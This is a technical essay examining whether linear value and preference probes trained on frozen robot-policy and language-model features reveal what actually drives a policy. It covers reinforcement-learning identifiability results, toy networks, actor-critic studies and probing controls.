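# Do value readouts trained on frozen features show what drives a policy?

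## What a value readout is and what it could tell us

A value readout is a small predictive model fitted to the internal activity of an AI system whose training is finished, to estimate how well things are going for that system or how much it favours one option over another. For example, a robot arm can learn tabletop tasks, such as pushing a plate or putting a wine bottle on a rack, by imitation. Its network receives camera images and a written instruction, and training adjusts the network until its output matches the action in a recorded demonstration. The training objective does not include success. After training, a researcher collects many attempts, notes which ones succeed, and fits a linear formula that predicts success from the network's internal activity. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) did this with several published robot policies in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*,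 and the formula predicted outcomes well.

A readout can predict success well whether or not the robot acts on an estimate of its own chances. The camera image already shows whether the plate is near its target, and a network that has to move the plate will preserve much of that image in its features. A researcher with success labels can then train a readout to predict success from those features.

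### Policies, features and values

A policy is a trained system that maps a situation s to an action a, or to probabilities over actions. A language model choosing its next words is one example. Each layer of the policy's network turns its input into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are called features or activations, written h. The features are frozen when the network's weights no longer change.

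Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, has precise terms for how good a situation or an action is. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definitions. If the policy earns rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, then

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s and follow the policy]

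Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take action a, then follow the policy]

advantage(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where E means the average over everything that could happen. V is the state value and Q the action value. Suppose the plate has slipped a little. If the robot regrasps, it succeeds 80% of the time; if it pushes on, 50%; and its policy regrasps one time in three. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, Q is 0.8 for regrasping and 0.5 for pushing on, V is 0.6, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.1. V is one number for the whole situation and cannot rank the two actions. Q and the advantage can.

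A value readout is a probe that predicts a value, such as expected reward, eventual success or preference. A probe is a small model that predicts some property from a network's features without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes to every layer of image classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Many training methods also fit a value estimator, called the critic, alongside the policy, but they use its estimates to decide which actions to reinforce, so the critic helps shape the policy.

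### How to fit one

Building a value readout starts with a set of runs that includes both successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues used 1,400 attempts at the tasks of LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, which gave them 311,719 frames. The researcher passes each frame's observation through the policy and stores the features from a chosen layer. A large network produces a feature vector for every patch of image and every word of text, so the researcher has to summarize them. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the vectors for each of two cameras and for the instruction, then joined the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. With language models, researchers often use the vector at the last word of the prompt.

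Next comes the target. The simplest is a label of 1 for a run that succeeded and 0 for one that failed. Zhang and colleagues used a discounted version. In a successful run of T steps, the frame at step t gets

v_t = γ^(T−1−t), with γ = 0.99,

and every frame of a failed run gets 0. A successful run of 150 steps thus has a target of about 0.22 at the start, 0.47 halfway through and 1 at the last frame. This is exactly the discounted return in a world that pays a reward of 1 on the final step of a success and nothing otherwise.

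The readout itself is usually linear:

v = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one per feature, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimise the squared gap between v and the target over all training frames, plus a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). For a yes-or-no target, a logistic function converts the same sum into a probability. The policy's parameters stay fixed throughout.

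The best possible predictor under squared error is the average return given the features. A well-fitted readout therefore approximates V for whatever policy produced the runs, which may not be the policy under study. Zhang and colleagues used the same set of runs with the features of every network they compared, so the target cannot be the state value of all those policies at once. They call their signal "value-like" because plain regression on outcomes does not enforce the step-to-step consistency of a true value function, in which each state's value equals the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

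Some researchers replace the linear formula with a small neural network, with varying gains. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) covers predicting a language model's success before it answers. Under ordinary decoding, a network with one hidden layer added little or nothing. On one test with a model set to reason at length, the network reached an AUC of 0.76, against 0.64 for the linear probe. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing.) A more flexible readout can find more, but it also does more of the computing itself, so its success is harder to credit to the policy.

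Finally, the researcher tests the readout on runs that were not used to fit it. Each run must go entirely into either the fitting set or the test set, because neighbouring frames of a run are nearly identical. A stricter test holds out entire tasks.

### Whose values?

A preference readout takes its labels from the policy's own choices, whereas the outcome readouts described so far take theirs from what happened afterwards. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered language models two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model completed. From these choices they computed a utility for each task, picking the utilities that made the observed choices most probable. They then fitted a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activations on reading it. They used a pool of 6,000 tasks and kept 1,000 of them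 for testing.

The two kinds of readout can give different results for the same policy. The robot with the slipped plate pushes on twice as often as it regrasps, although regrasping works better. An accurate outcome readout over actions would score regrasping higher, while an accurate preference readout would score pushing on higher. The preference target is more relevant to what drives the policy, because it at least describes the policy's behaviour. But a readout can fit that behaviour without showing what drives it. Choices between tasks partly follow the tasks' topics, and a probe could predict them from topic alone, which is why Gilg and colleagues went on to intervene on the direction their probe had found.

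Both kinds also differ from a value estimator that sits inside the policy and trains with it. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a garment-folding robot that won the simulation round of the LeHome Challenge 2026, a robotics competition, and came second in its real-world final. The robot's network has several extra output layers, or heads, one of which predicts the probability that the current attempt will succeed. This success head has the same form as a readout, a linear map from a single feature vector, which is computed only from the camera images. But errors in the success prediction also update the shared network during training, with a weight of 0.05 compared with 1.0 for errors in the actions, so the value target partly shapes the features.

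The estimates also shape the folding policy in other ways. They are used to calculate the advantage, and the training loop loads high-advantage frames more often and gives the advantage to the policy as an input. Another head estimates the advantage of the actions the policy is about to take by predicting how far the result will exceed or fall short of the success head's forecast. When candidate selection is on, the robot generates several action sequences and executes the one this head scores highest, so the executed action depends on a value estimate by construction.

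The part of the network that generates the candidates may or may not also depend on the success estimate. Shared training makes common features more likely, but Larchenko writes that he did not properly ablate the architecture, that is, remove its parts one by one to see what each contributed. A frozen readout, by contrast, cannot have put the information into the features, so whatever it finds was there without it. But because the readout changed nothing in the network, its existence gives no reason to think the policy depends on what it finds. A probe can also be trained while the network is still learning, as Alain and Bengio note, provided the software blocks the probe's corrections from reaching the network.

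### Decodable, usable, used

If a readout trained on frozen features predicts success accurately, the most modest claim it could support is that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict success from the features. The evidence for this is accuracy on held-out runs, compared with that of cruder predictors. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe used one feature vector, taken before a language model had written anything, to predict whether the model's code would pass the tests. The probe's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone, so part of the signal was available without looking inside the model, and the gap between the scores shows how much the features added.

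A stronger claim is that a selector outside the policy could use the readout to choose better actions. To test this, an experimenter has the policy propose several actions, executes the one the readout scores highest, and checks whether this succeeds more often than choosing randomly among the same proposals. A readout of V can rank actions only by scoring the situation each one leads to, as Zhang and colleagues did with a simulator. A higher success rate would show that the information is good enough to guide the choice of actions, but not that the policy uses it. If the selector also chooses better than the policy's usual procedure, the policy was probably leaving some of the information unused.

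The strongest claim is that the policy itself uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) observes that early work on probing language networks largely assumed this. The probe is trained separately from the policy, and its score does not involve the policy's own task. A network can carry information that no later layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, accordingly lists "the model uses P" among the claims that probing alone cannot support, where P is the property the probe predicts.

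The claim that a value signal *drives* a policy is causal. It means that changing the signal inside the network, while the input stays the same, changes the action in the way the value interpretation predicted beforehand. Researchers make such changes by ablation (removing or zeroing part of the features), activation patching (replacing activations from one input with those from another) and steering (adding a chosen direction to the features while the network runs). For a preference readout with weights w, adding a positive multiple of w to the features that represent option A should make the policy choose A more often, subtracting it should make the policy choose A less often, and adding a random direction of the same length should have neither effect.

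The direction is essential to the definition because almost any large disturbance to a network changes its behaviour. If scrambling a layer makes a robot drop a plate, we learn nothing about value. State value, V, is harder to test because raising the estimate equally for every action doesn't change their ranking. An experimenter who manipulates V therefore has to name in advance a behaviour that should depend on it, such as abandoning a grasp when success looks unlikely.

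A policy might depend heavily on a value estimate that isn't useful for other purposes. If the estimate is wrong, for example, an outside selector that relied on it would choose badly.

### What people want readouts for

Monitoring requires only that the relevant information can be decoded from the policy's features. Podolinsky and colleagues built a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) to warn that a robot is about to fail. It takes under a millisecond per step, and they set its alarm threshold to limit both false alarms and failures caught too late. Earlier, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, detected failures with heads of only one or two layers. An alarm like this works even if the policy uses none of the information the alarm detects, but it has to keep working in new conditions. On unseen tasks, the promised limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86%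 of the runs that Podolinsky and colleagues had certified.

Confidence estimates for language models are similar. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses linear probes to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, from features taken both before and after the model solves the problem, as an alternative to asking the model how sure it is. A user deciding whether to trust an answer doesn't need to know whether the model's choice of words depended on that probability. Choosing among candidate actions is more demanding, because the scores must separate good options from bad ones in the same situation.

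Learning what a system prefers is the most demanding use of a value readout. Gilg and colleagues want to know whether language models represent options as good or bad for themselves in context, a question they connect to the welfare of AI systems. They see preference readouts as an easy way to measure how models value different outcomes. A score that merely correlates with past choices is a poor substitute here for what the choices depend on, because a new prompt or kind of task can break the correlation without any sign of it in the readout.

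## What theory says a policy must represent

To choose well, a policy has to rank the available actions. It doesn't need to represent state value, V, which measures how well things are going overall. So even a perfect readout of V may measure something the policy doesn't need.

### Ranking is enough

Suppose two actions have action values of 1 and 0 in one situation, and 101 and 100 in another. A common way to turn action values into choices is the softmax rule:

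π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions, and the temperature τ sets how evenly the policy spreads probability across them. At τ = 1, the better action in the first situation gets a probability of e/(e + 1), about 73%, and the other gets about 27%. The second situation gives the same split, because the extra 100 multiplies every exponential by e¹⁰⁰ and the factor cancels. The state values are about 0.73 and 100.73, but a policy could follow the rule exactly in both situations without representing that difference anywhere in its network.

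*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) calls a policy "advantage-based" if its action probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a situation, and notes that almost all policies used in reinforcement learning are advantage-based. These include softmax policies and greedy policies, which always take the action with the highest Q-value. A greedy policy needs even less information than a softmax policy, because the size of the differences doesn't affect which action it takes.

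State values can still matter to a program that searches ahead, as many chess programs do, because it compares the V of the states its moves would lead to. The V of its current state doesn't affect that comparison, but that is what a readout fitted to the current camera frame is trained to predict.

An exception arises when one action has a fixed, known value. If abandoning a grasp is always worth 0.3, a robot's policy must represent whether continuing is worth more than 0.3, which is close to representing V.

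### What action probabilities leave open

The softmax rule also arises as the best policy for a slightly modified objective. Under the ordinary objective, the best policy can put all its probability on one action. Many training methods add a bonus for spreading probability out, equal to τ times the entropy, −Σ π log π. Let Q(s, a) count the reward and all later bonuses. In a given situation the policy then has to maximise

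Σ_a π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s)]

with the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, which requires Q(s, a) − τ log π(a|s) to be the same number for every action. Call that number V(s). The objective is an average of equal terms, so V(s) is also the maximum itself, the value of the situation with bonuses included. Rearranging gives

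log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

and because the probabilities add up to 1, V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Both Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derive this identity.

It is tempting to read the identity backwards and recover V from the action probabilities. That fails, because V(s) is the same for every action. Subtracting the equation for action b from the one for action a leaves

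Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = τ [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)]

so anyone who knows the temperature can recover the gaps between action values, but not their level. A deterministic policy gives away less. As *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, it reveals which action is best and nothing about the margin.

Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, runs into the same invariance. Extra rewards can easily distort behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls a simulated bicycle whose designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of extra reward is always safe. Assign any number Φ(s) to each situation,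 and on every step from s to s′ add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, each Φ added on one step cancels the Φ subtracted on the next, leaving only −Φ(s) for the starting situation. So Q and V both fall by Φ(s) for any policy, and the advantage stays the same. If Φ equals the optimal V, the new optimal V is zero everywhere, but the best actions don't change.

Two researchers who describe the same task with rewards that differ by a shaping term will train outcome readouts that predict different state values from the same frozen features. Both readouts may be accurate, even though the policy is the same.

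Wiewiora extended the result by comparing two learners. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values. Given the same experiences, both make the same updates, so their stored values differ by Φ(s) throughout learning while their action probabilities are identical. An observer therefore can't tell from a learner's choices which set of values it has stored.

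Cao and colleagues give the general result for soft-optimal policies, meaning those that are best under the objective with the entropy bonus. Take any policy that gives every action some probability, and choose any function v(s) whatever. Exactly one reward function makes the policy soft-optimal with v as its state value:

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Adding the discounted value of the next situation to the reward gives Q(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s), and putting that into the softmax rule returns the original policy. Counting unknowns supports the same conclusion. With 10 situations and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers, but the policy supplies only 30 independent probabilities, which leaves the 10 state values undetermined.

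Setting v to zero everywhere gives the reward τ log π(a|s). So a language model trained purely to imitate text is soft-optimal for a reward that is higher for words the model was already more likely to produce. We can always describe such a policy as maximising some value, but that is no evidence that the network computes one.

In later work, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the set of compatible rewards with the same free function of the situation, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general spaces of situations and actions. For policies without the entropy bonus, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies, of which shaping is only one kind.

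More information can close the gap. Cao and colleagues show that policies for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. If the reward is already known, Nachum and colleagues prove that only one pair of policy and state value satisfies

V(s) − γV(s′) = r(s, a) − τ log π(a|s)

for every situation and action (here in the version for environments without chance). But the policy in that pair is the soft-optimal one for that reward, and a robot trained by imitation need not be anywhere near optimal for the success labels that a researcher adds later.

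In the usual models of choice, only differences between utilities affect which option is chosen, so preference readouts fitted to choices have no natural zero. They can show that a language model favours one task over another, but choices between pairs of tasks cannot show whether the model represents either task as good or bad.

### A toy network

This proves that a policy would behave the same without a state value, so we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it has one. A network small enough to write out in full shows how a readout can go wrong as a result.

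Consider a game that lasts one step and offers two actions, A and B. The policy's network has two features. Feature u is +1 when A is better by one point and −1 when B is. Feature v is the average payout of the two actions, so

Q(A) = v + u/2 and Q(B) = v − u/2

The output layer computes the probability of A as 1/(1 + e^(−u)), with a weight of 1 on u and 0 on v. This is exactly the softmax policy at temperature 1. When u = 1, the policy picks the better action 73% of the time, whether v is 0.5, which gives the action values (1, 0), or 100.5, which gives (101, 100).

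The state value under this policy is v + 0.23, whatever u is. A linear readout with a weight of 0 on u, a weight of 1 on v and a constant of 0.23 therefore predicts it without error. Changing v inside the network from 0.5 to 100.5, with u held fixed, raises the readout by 100 but does not change the action probabilities. The network might contain v only because an earlier layer copies it from the screen.

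In this version, a researcher who checked whether the readout predicts the policy's actions would find no relation and might become suspicious. Now suppose the two features are correlated, so that v is 100.5 in nine out of ten situations where A is better and 0.5 in nine out of ten where B is better, with both kinds of situation equally common. The policy now chooses A about 68% of the time when the readout is high and about 32% of the time when it is low. The readout predicts the return perfectly and the actions fairly well, but changing v still has no effect on the actions.

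The problem is worse when u and v are perfectly correlated. If the researcher has also rescaled the features to the same range, ridge regression splits the weight evenly between them. Adding the readout's direction to the features then changes u as well as v. Starting from u = −1, adding one unit to each feature raises the probability of A from 27% to 50%. All of this effect comes through u, even though the policy appears to respond to value.

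Correlations like this are probably typical. When a gripper is close to a plate, closing it is sensible and success is also likely. To separate the two, a researcher must either intervene on one feature alone or use situations that break the correlation, such as levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin is not in its usual place.

### Recovering what an agent expected

A value estimate also compresses the future into one number. Someone may read that number correctly and still not know which outcome the agent expected. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that in general nobody can recover an agent's intended outcome after training, and that the information has to be collected while the agent learns.

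The proof uses an environment with seven situations. At the start, the agent can move to an upper or a lower branch, with no reward for either move. Each branch then offers two final moves, one worth 2 points and the other worth 1. A fully trained agent assigns a value of 2 to both opening moves. The starting situation therefore has a value of 2 whether the agent is heading for the 2 points in the upper branch or those in the lower one, so its choice of branch cannot be inferred from that value.

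The theorem rests on narrow assumptions. The agent is a tabular Q-learner, meaning that it stores a separate number for every combination of situation and action, and it breaks ties arbitrarily. The environment has several equally good policies. Most importantly, Yau and colleagues ask what one can infer from the Q-values and explicitly set aside the computations that produce them. A deep network's hidden features can contain far more than its value output, so the theorem does not rule out finding expected outcomes in those features. Even in the seven-situation example, someone with the whole table and the rules of the environment could follow the best moves from each branch to see where they lead.

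One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers made a related point, reading the proof as a single counterexample, which shows only that recovery is not always possible. The theorem is worded more strongly, to mean that recovery is impossible in any environment with several optimal policies. The reviewer's reading seems right, though it still leaves after-the-fact explanations without a general guarantee.

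Yau and colleagues instead propose a "belief map", H(s, a), which records how often the agent expects to visit each situation after taking action a in situation s. Every time the agent updates a Q-value, it updates the map with the same learning rate and the same choice of next action. If both start at zero, multiplying each situation's expected visits by its reward and adding the results gives exactly the Q-value at every stage of learning. Deep networks start from random weights, so their map is only an approximation.

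In blackjack, the method gave a plausible explanation of why an agent played poorly. The agent had learned from a small, fixed set of past hands. Its belief map put too much weight on going bust after taking another card, and it stopped drawing early. Simulating the game forward would have shown the actual results of taking another card, which differ from what the agent had learned to expect.

The same reviewer asked what the maps add to simulation, which is easy to run, and after reading the reply still wanted evidence that such mismatches matter in realistic settings. The NeurIPS meta-review repeats the complaint. Another reviewer wanted a way to check that the maps reflect intent at all, for example by using them to change the agent's behaviour. The maps therefore need the same kind of causal test as a value readout, because their consistency with the Q-values follows from how they are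 computed and does not show that the agent uses anything like a map when it acts.

A researcher can train a probe on frozen features to predict future situations as easily as future reward, but the probe's labels come from what actually happened. When the agent's expectations were wrong, as in the blackjack case, a probe that predicts outcomes accurately will not show what the agent expected.

### What actors and critics encode

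Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) alongside a critic, which estimates value, and the two often share their early layers. If choosing actions and estimating value require different information, the actor and critic should learn different features when trained as separate networks. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, using three training algorithms on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and on simulated control tasks with distracting videos in the image.

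The paper's first example is an imaginary assembly line where an agent accepts or rejects parts one at a time, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. The ideal actor needs to distinguish only two cases, accept and reject, while the ideal critic must distinguish every possible state value, which depends on how many parts are left. An agent with only the critic's ideal features could not tell good parts from bad ones, so its best option would be to reject everything.

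After training, the team sampled 4,096 time steps and estimated the mutual information between the features and each of four quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For value, they used the discounted reward that the agent went on to collect, which is also the target of an outcome readout. The table shows results on Procgen for PPO, a widely used algorithm, as changes from a network in which the actor and critic share features.

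| What the features reveal | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor and critic specialised mostly as the theory predicts. The critic's features contained more information about the level and about how one moment leads to the next, and the actor's contained more about actions. Value was the exception, because the separate actor's features contained 37% more information about future reward than the shared features did. A separate actor has no value target of its own, and on the assembly line it would need no value information.

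Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. The critic's estimates enter the actor's training through the advantage, so they might have trained the actor to extract value information from the images, or led it to situations whose images contain more of it. The team calculated what fraction of the value information in the images survived in the actor's features. It was about 89% with shared features and 90% with separate ones, so the images had become more informative about value, while the actor had become no better at extracting that information.

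This is direct evidence that an actor's features can be rich in value information even when no one trained them to predict value. An outcome readout fitted to such an actor might well succeed, partly because of where the agent goes and what it sees there.

The study does not show that the information is useless to the actor. In two of the algorithms, scores were better when the actor's features were also trained to predict value on large and varied batches of data. An objective that arranged the features by differences in state value generally made scores worse. Garcin and colleagues think information helps if it holds across levels, whatever it is about. They measured what the features contain but did not intervene on them, so we don't know whether the finished actors use any of that information.

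### Agents that choose by adding up values

Some agents use value estimates to choose actions because their designers built them that way. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) split the reward into parts and gave the network a separate output head for each part. In one test, an agent collected fruit on a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible fruit locations. Each location had its own head, which estimated the value of moving in each of the four directions. The agent added the ten estimates for each direction and moved in the direction with the highest total.

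Here the agent picks its action from the sum of the heads' outputs, and a large enough change to one output changes the action, so nobody needs a probe to find out whether the values take part in the decision. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used this property to explain agents to people. They trained driving agents with different priorities. One earned 8 points for keeping to the right-most lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up. Participants who saw bar charts of the separate values were better at working out what each agent prioritised. The researchers contrast these charts with explanations generated after training, which may not be faithful to how the agent decides.

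A value estimate can contribute to a decision and still be inaccurate. In the fruit task, the agent did best when its heads learned the values of moving completely at random. Those values did not accurately predict what the agent would collect, since it did not move at random, but they ranked the directions well. Very different value functions can produce the same greedy policy, so Van Seijen and colleagues picked one that was easy to learn.

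Nor does a large value mean a large influence. Suppose a driving agent adds up three components for two actions:

| Component | Stay in lane | Change lane |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 90 | 90 |
| Speed | 3 | 1 |
| Lane position | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 94 | 93 |

Safety makes up nearly all of the total, but without it the agent would still stay in its lane, by 4 to 3. Without the speed component it would change lanes, by 92 to 91. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) built a measure of influence on this idea in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It compares the direction in which the critic would push the action with and without a given component, so a component that is large but nearly the same for every action scores low. For a simulated two-legged walker, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling during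 most of one run. The penalty had more influence when the walker was about to fall into a pit and when it got stuck.

That walker is an actor-critic system, though, so its critic affects behaviour only through training. At run time the actor chooses actions from the situation alone, and deleting the critic would not change them. The influence measure therefore describes how the critic shapes the policy during training, which may differ from what the finished policy computes.

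MacGlashan and colleagues found that the penalty for falling put enough pressure on walkers to keep them standing still early in training. When the penalty started with a small weight that was gradually raised, the walkers made more forward progress. But some of a critic's errors hardly matter. In a moon-landing game, the critic sometimes predicted a positive value for crashing, although the game never rewards a crash. Forcing those predictions to stay negative made them easier to interpret but did not affect how the policy learned.

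MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that the link is even weaker in methods that train the actor on the rewards it actually received and use the critic less. A policy trained purely by imitation has no critic, so if its features contain an estimate of success, that estimate did not come from a value target or a critic's feedback.

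## Why accurate probes can mislead

A probe can score well because of the features it reads, its own capacity to learn, or quirks in the data. Researchers showed this between 2019 and 2021 on language networks much smaller than today's. Newer work has found similar problems in probes that predict success.

### Arbitrary labels

A language network turns each word of a sentence into a feature vector, and a probe can predict the word's part of speech from that vector with about 97% accuracy. A flexible probe might manage this partly by memorising which words are usually nouns. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random. "Cat" might become a verb and "run" a preposition, and each would keep its label in every sentence. The labels have no connection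 with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task and defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied it to ELMo, a language network from 2018:

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

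Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on part-of-speech tagging and by more than 21 points on the arbitrary task. A probe this flexible would probably score well whether or not ELMo had organised its features by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity, the gap in accuracy between the two tasks, to 16.6 points and left tagging accuracy almost unchanged. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's flexibility, did not reliably improve selectivity.

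Selectivity can also show a difference between two sets of features that accuracy barely registers. A linear probe reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version of the network with untrained upper layers, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and only 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained features relied more on recognising individual words. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the features it is given.

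Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorising each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on arbitrary labels can only come from the probe. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on such a task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper had suggested otherwise. Arbitrary labels are easier to learn if the features identify each word clearly, so low selectivity may partly reflect the features.

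Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. This measure reflects the effort a probe needs as well as its accuracy. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, quotes one of their results, in which accuracy was 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on arbitrary ones, but transmitting the real labels took 85 kilobits, compared with 470 for the arbitrary ones.

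Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build them for anything larger. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built one for a target close to success. They had a language model reason step by step, then copied the features at each word of its reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. The label was whether the second run gave the correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe predicted this label with an average AUC of 0.84 across 25 tasks.

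Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might only be detecting each word's position. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the real labels among words at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but broke the link to particular questions. The AUC fell to 0.55. It was 0.62 when they instead gave all words at a position the same random label. Position therefore explains only a small part of the original score. For a robot, the timestep could be a similar confound, which could be tested by shuffling success labels among frames from the same task and timestep.

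### Properties a network doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network would encode a property that could not help with its task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, from a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs. A network trained on these pairs can't use tense to choose an answer, because tense never varies. They also trained a comparison network on the same number of ordinary pairs.

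They then froze both networks and fitted probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. The verbs in the probe's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so it could not succeed by memorising them. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. These are the results for one of the four network designs, where guessing would give 50%:

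| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Subject number | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Object number | 76.11% | 75.48% |

Making a property useless for the task barely changed how well a probe could read it. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which came from earlier training on other text. With random initial vectors and the full dataset, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.40%. But whether a property was useful still made little difference, as tense accuracy was 63.75% when tense had varied in training and 63.07% when it hadn't.

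The filter's tense labels matched those of an established probing dataset only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the data. A synthetic version of the experiment avoids this problem. Networks learned to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about it.

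The same may be true of robot policies trained by imitation. If every demonstration succeeds, eventual success is as constant in the training data as the past tense was here. It can't help the network predict the demonstrated action, but a readout may still detect it, just as the probes detected tense.

### What each control can exclude

Three of the sources of error covered in Belinkov's review of the probing literature matter most for value readouts. The probe may have learned the task itself, relying little on what the network has learned. The dataset may contain a shortcut, a cue that usually accompanies the target and is easier to detect. Or the features may contain the information without the policy using it.

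Each common control either compares the original probe with another probe or tests it on harder cases. The table covers the case where the original probe clearly outperforms the other probe or still does well on the harder cases.

| Control | What the researcher does | What it can exclude | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Refits the probe with randomly reassigned labels | Probe learned the task: memorisation, or leaks between fitting and test data | Shortcuts, since a full shuffle breaks them too |
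| Untrained network | Reads the same architecture with random weights | Probe learned the task from whatever the architecture passes along | Shortcuts that training made easier to read |
| Random projections | Multiplies the input by a random matrix to get a similar number of features | Probe learned the task simply because it had many features to work with | Shortcuts that training made easier to read |
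| Raw inputs | Fits a probe to pixels, joint positions or prompt length | Simple shortcuts visible in those inputs | Shortcuts that take some processing to see |
| Unrelated encoder | Feeds the same inputs to a different network | Shortcuts that any capable network would expose | Shortcuts that this network exposes better |
| Matched pairs | Compares a success with a failure from the same task and timestep | Shortcuts through anything the pair has in common | Every other shortcut |
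| Held-out tasks | Tests the probe on tasks it was not fitted to | Memorised success rates or appearances of particular tasks | Shortcuts common to all tasks |

Zhang and colleagues used most of these controls on their robot policies.

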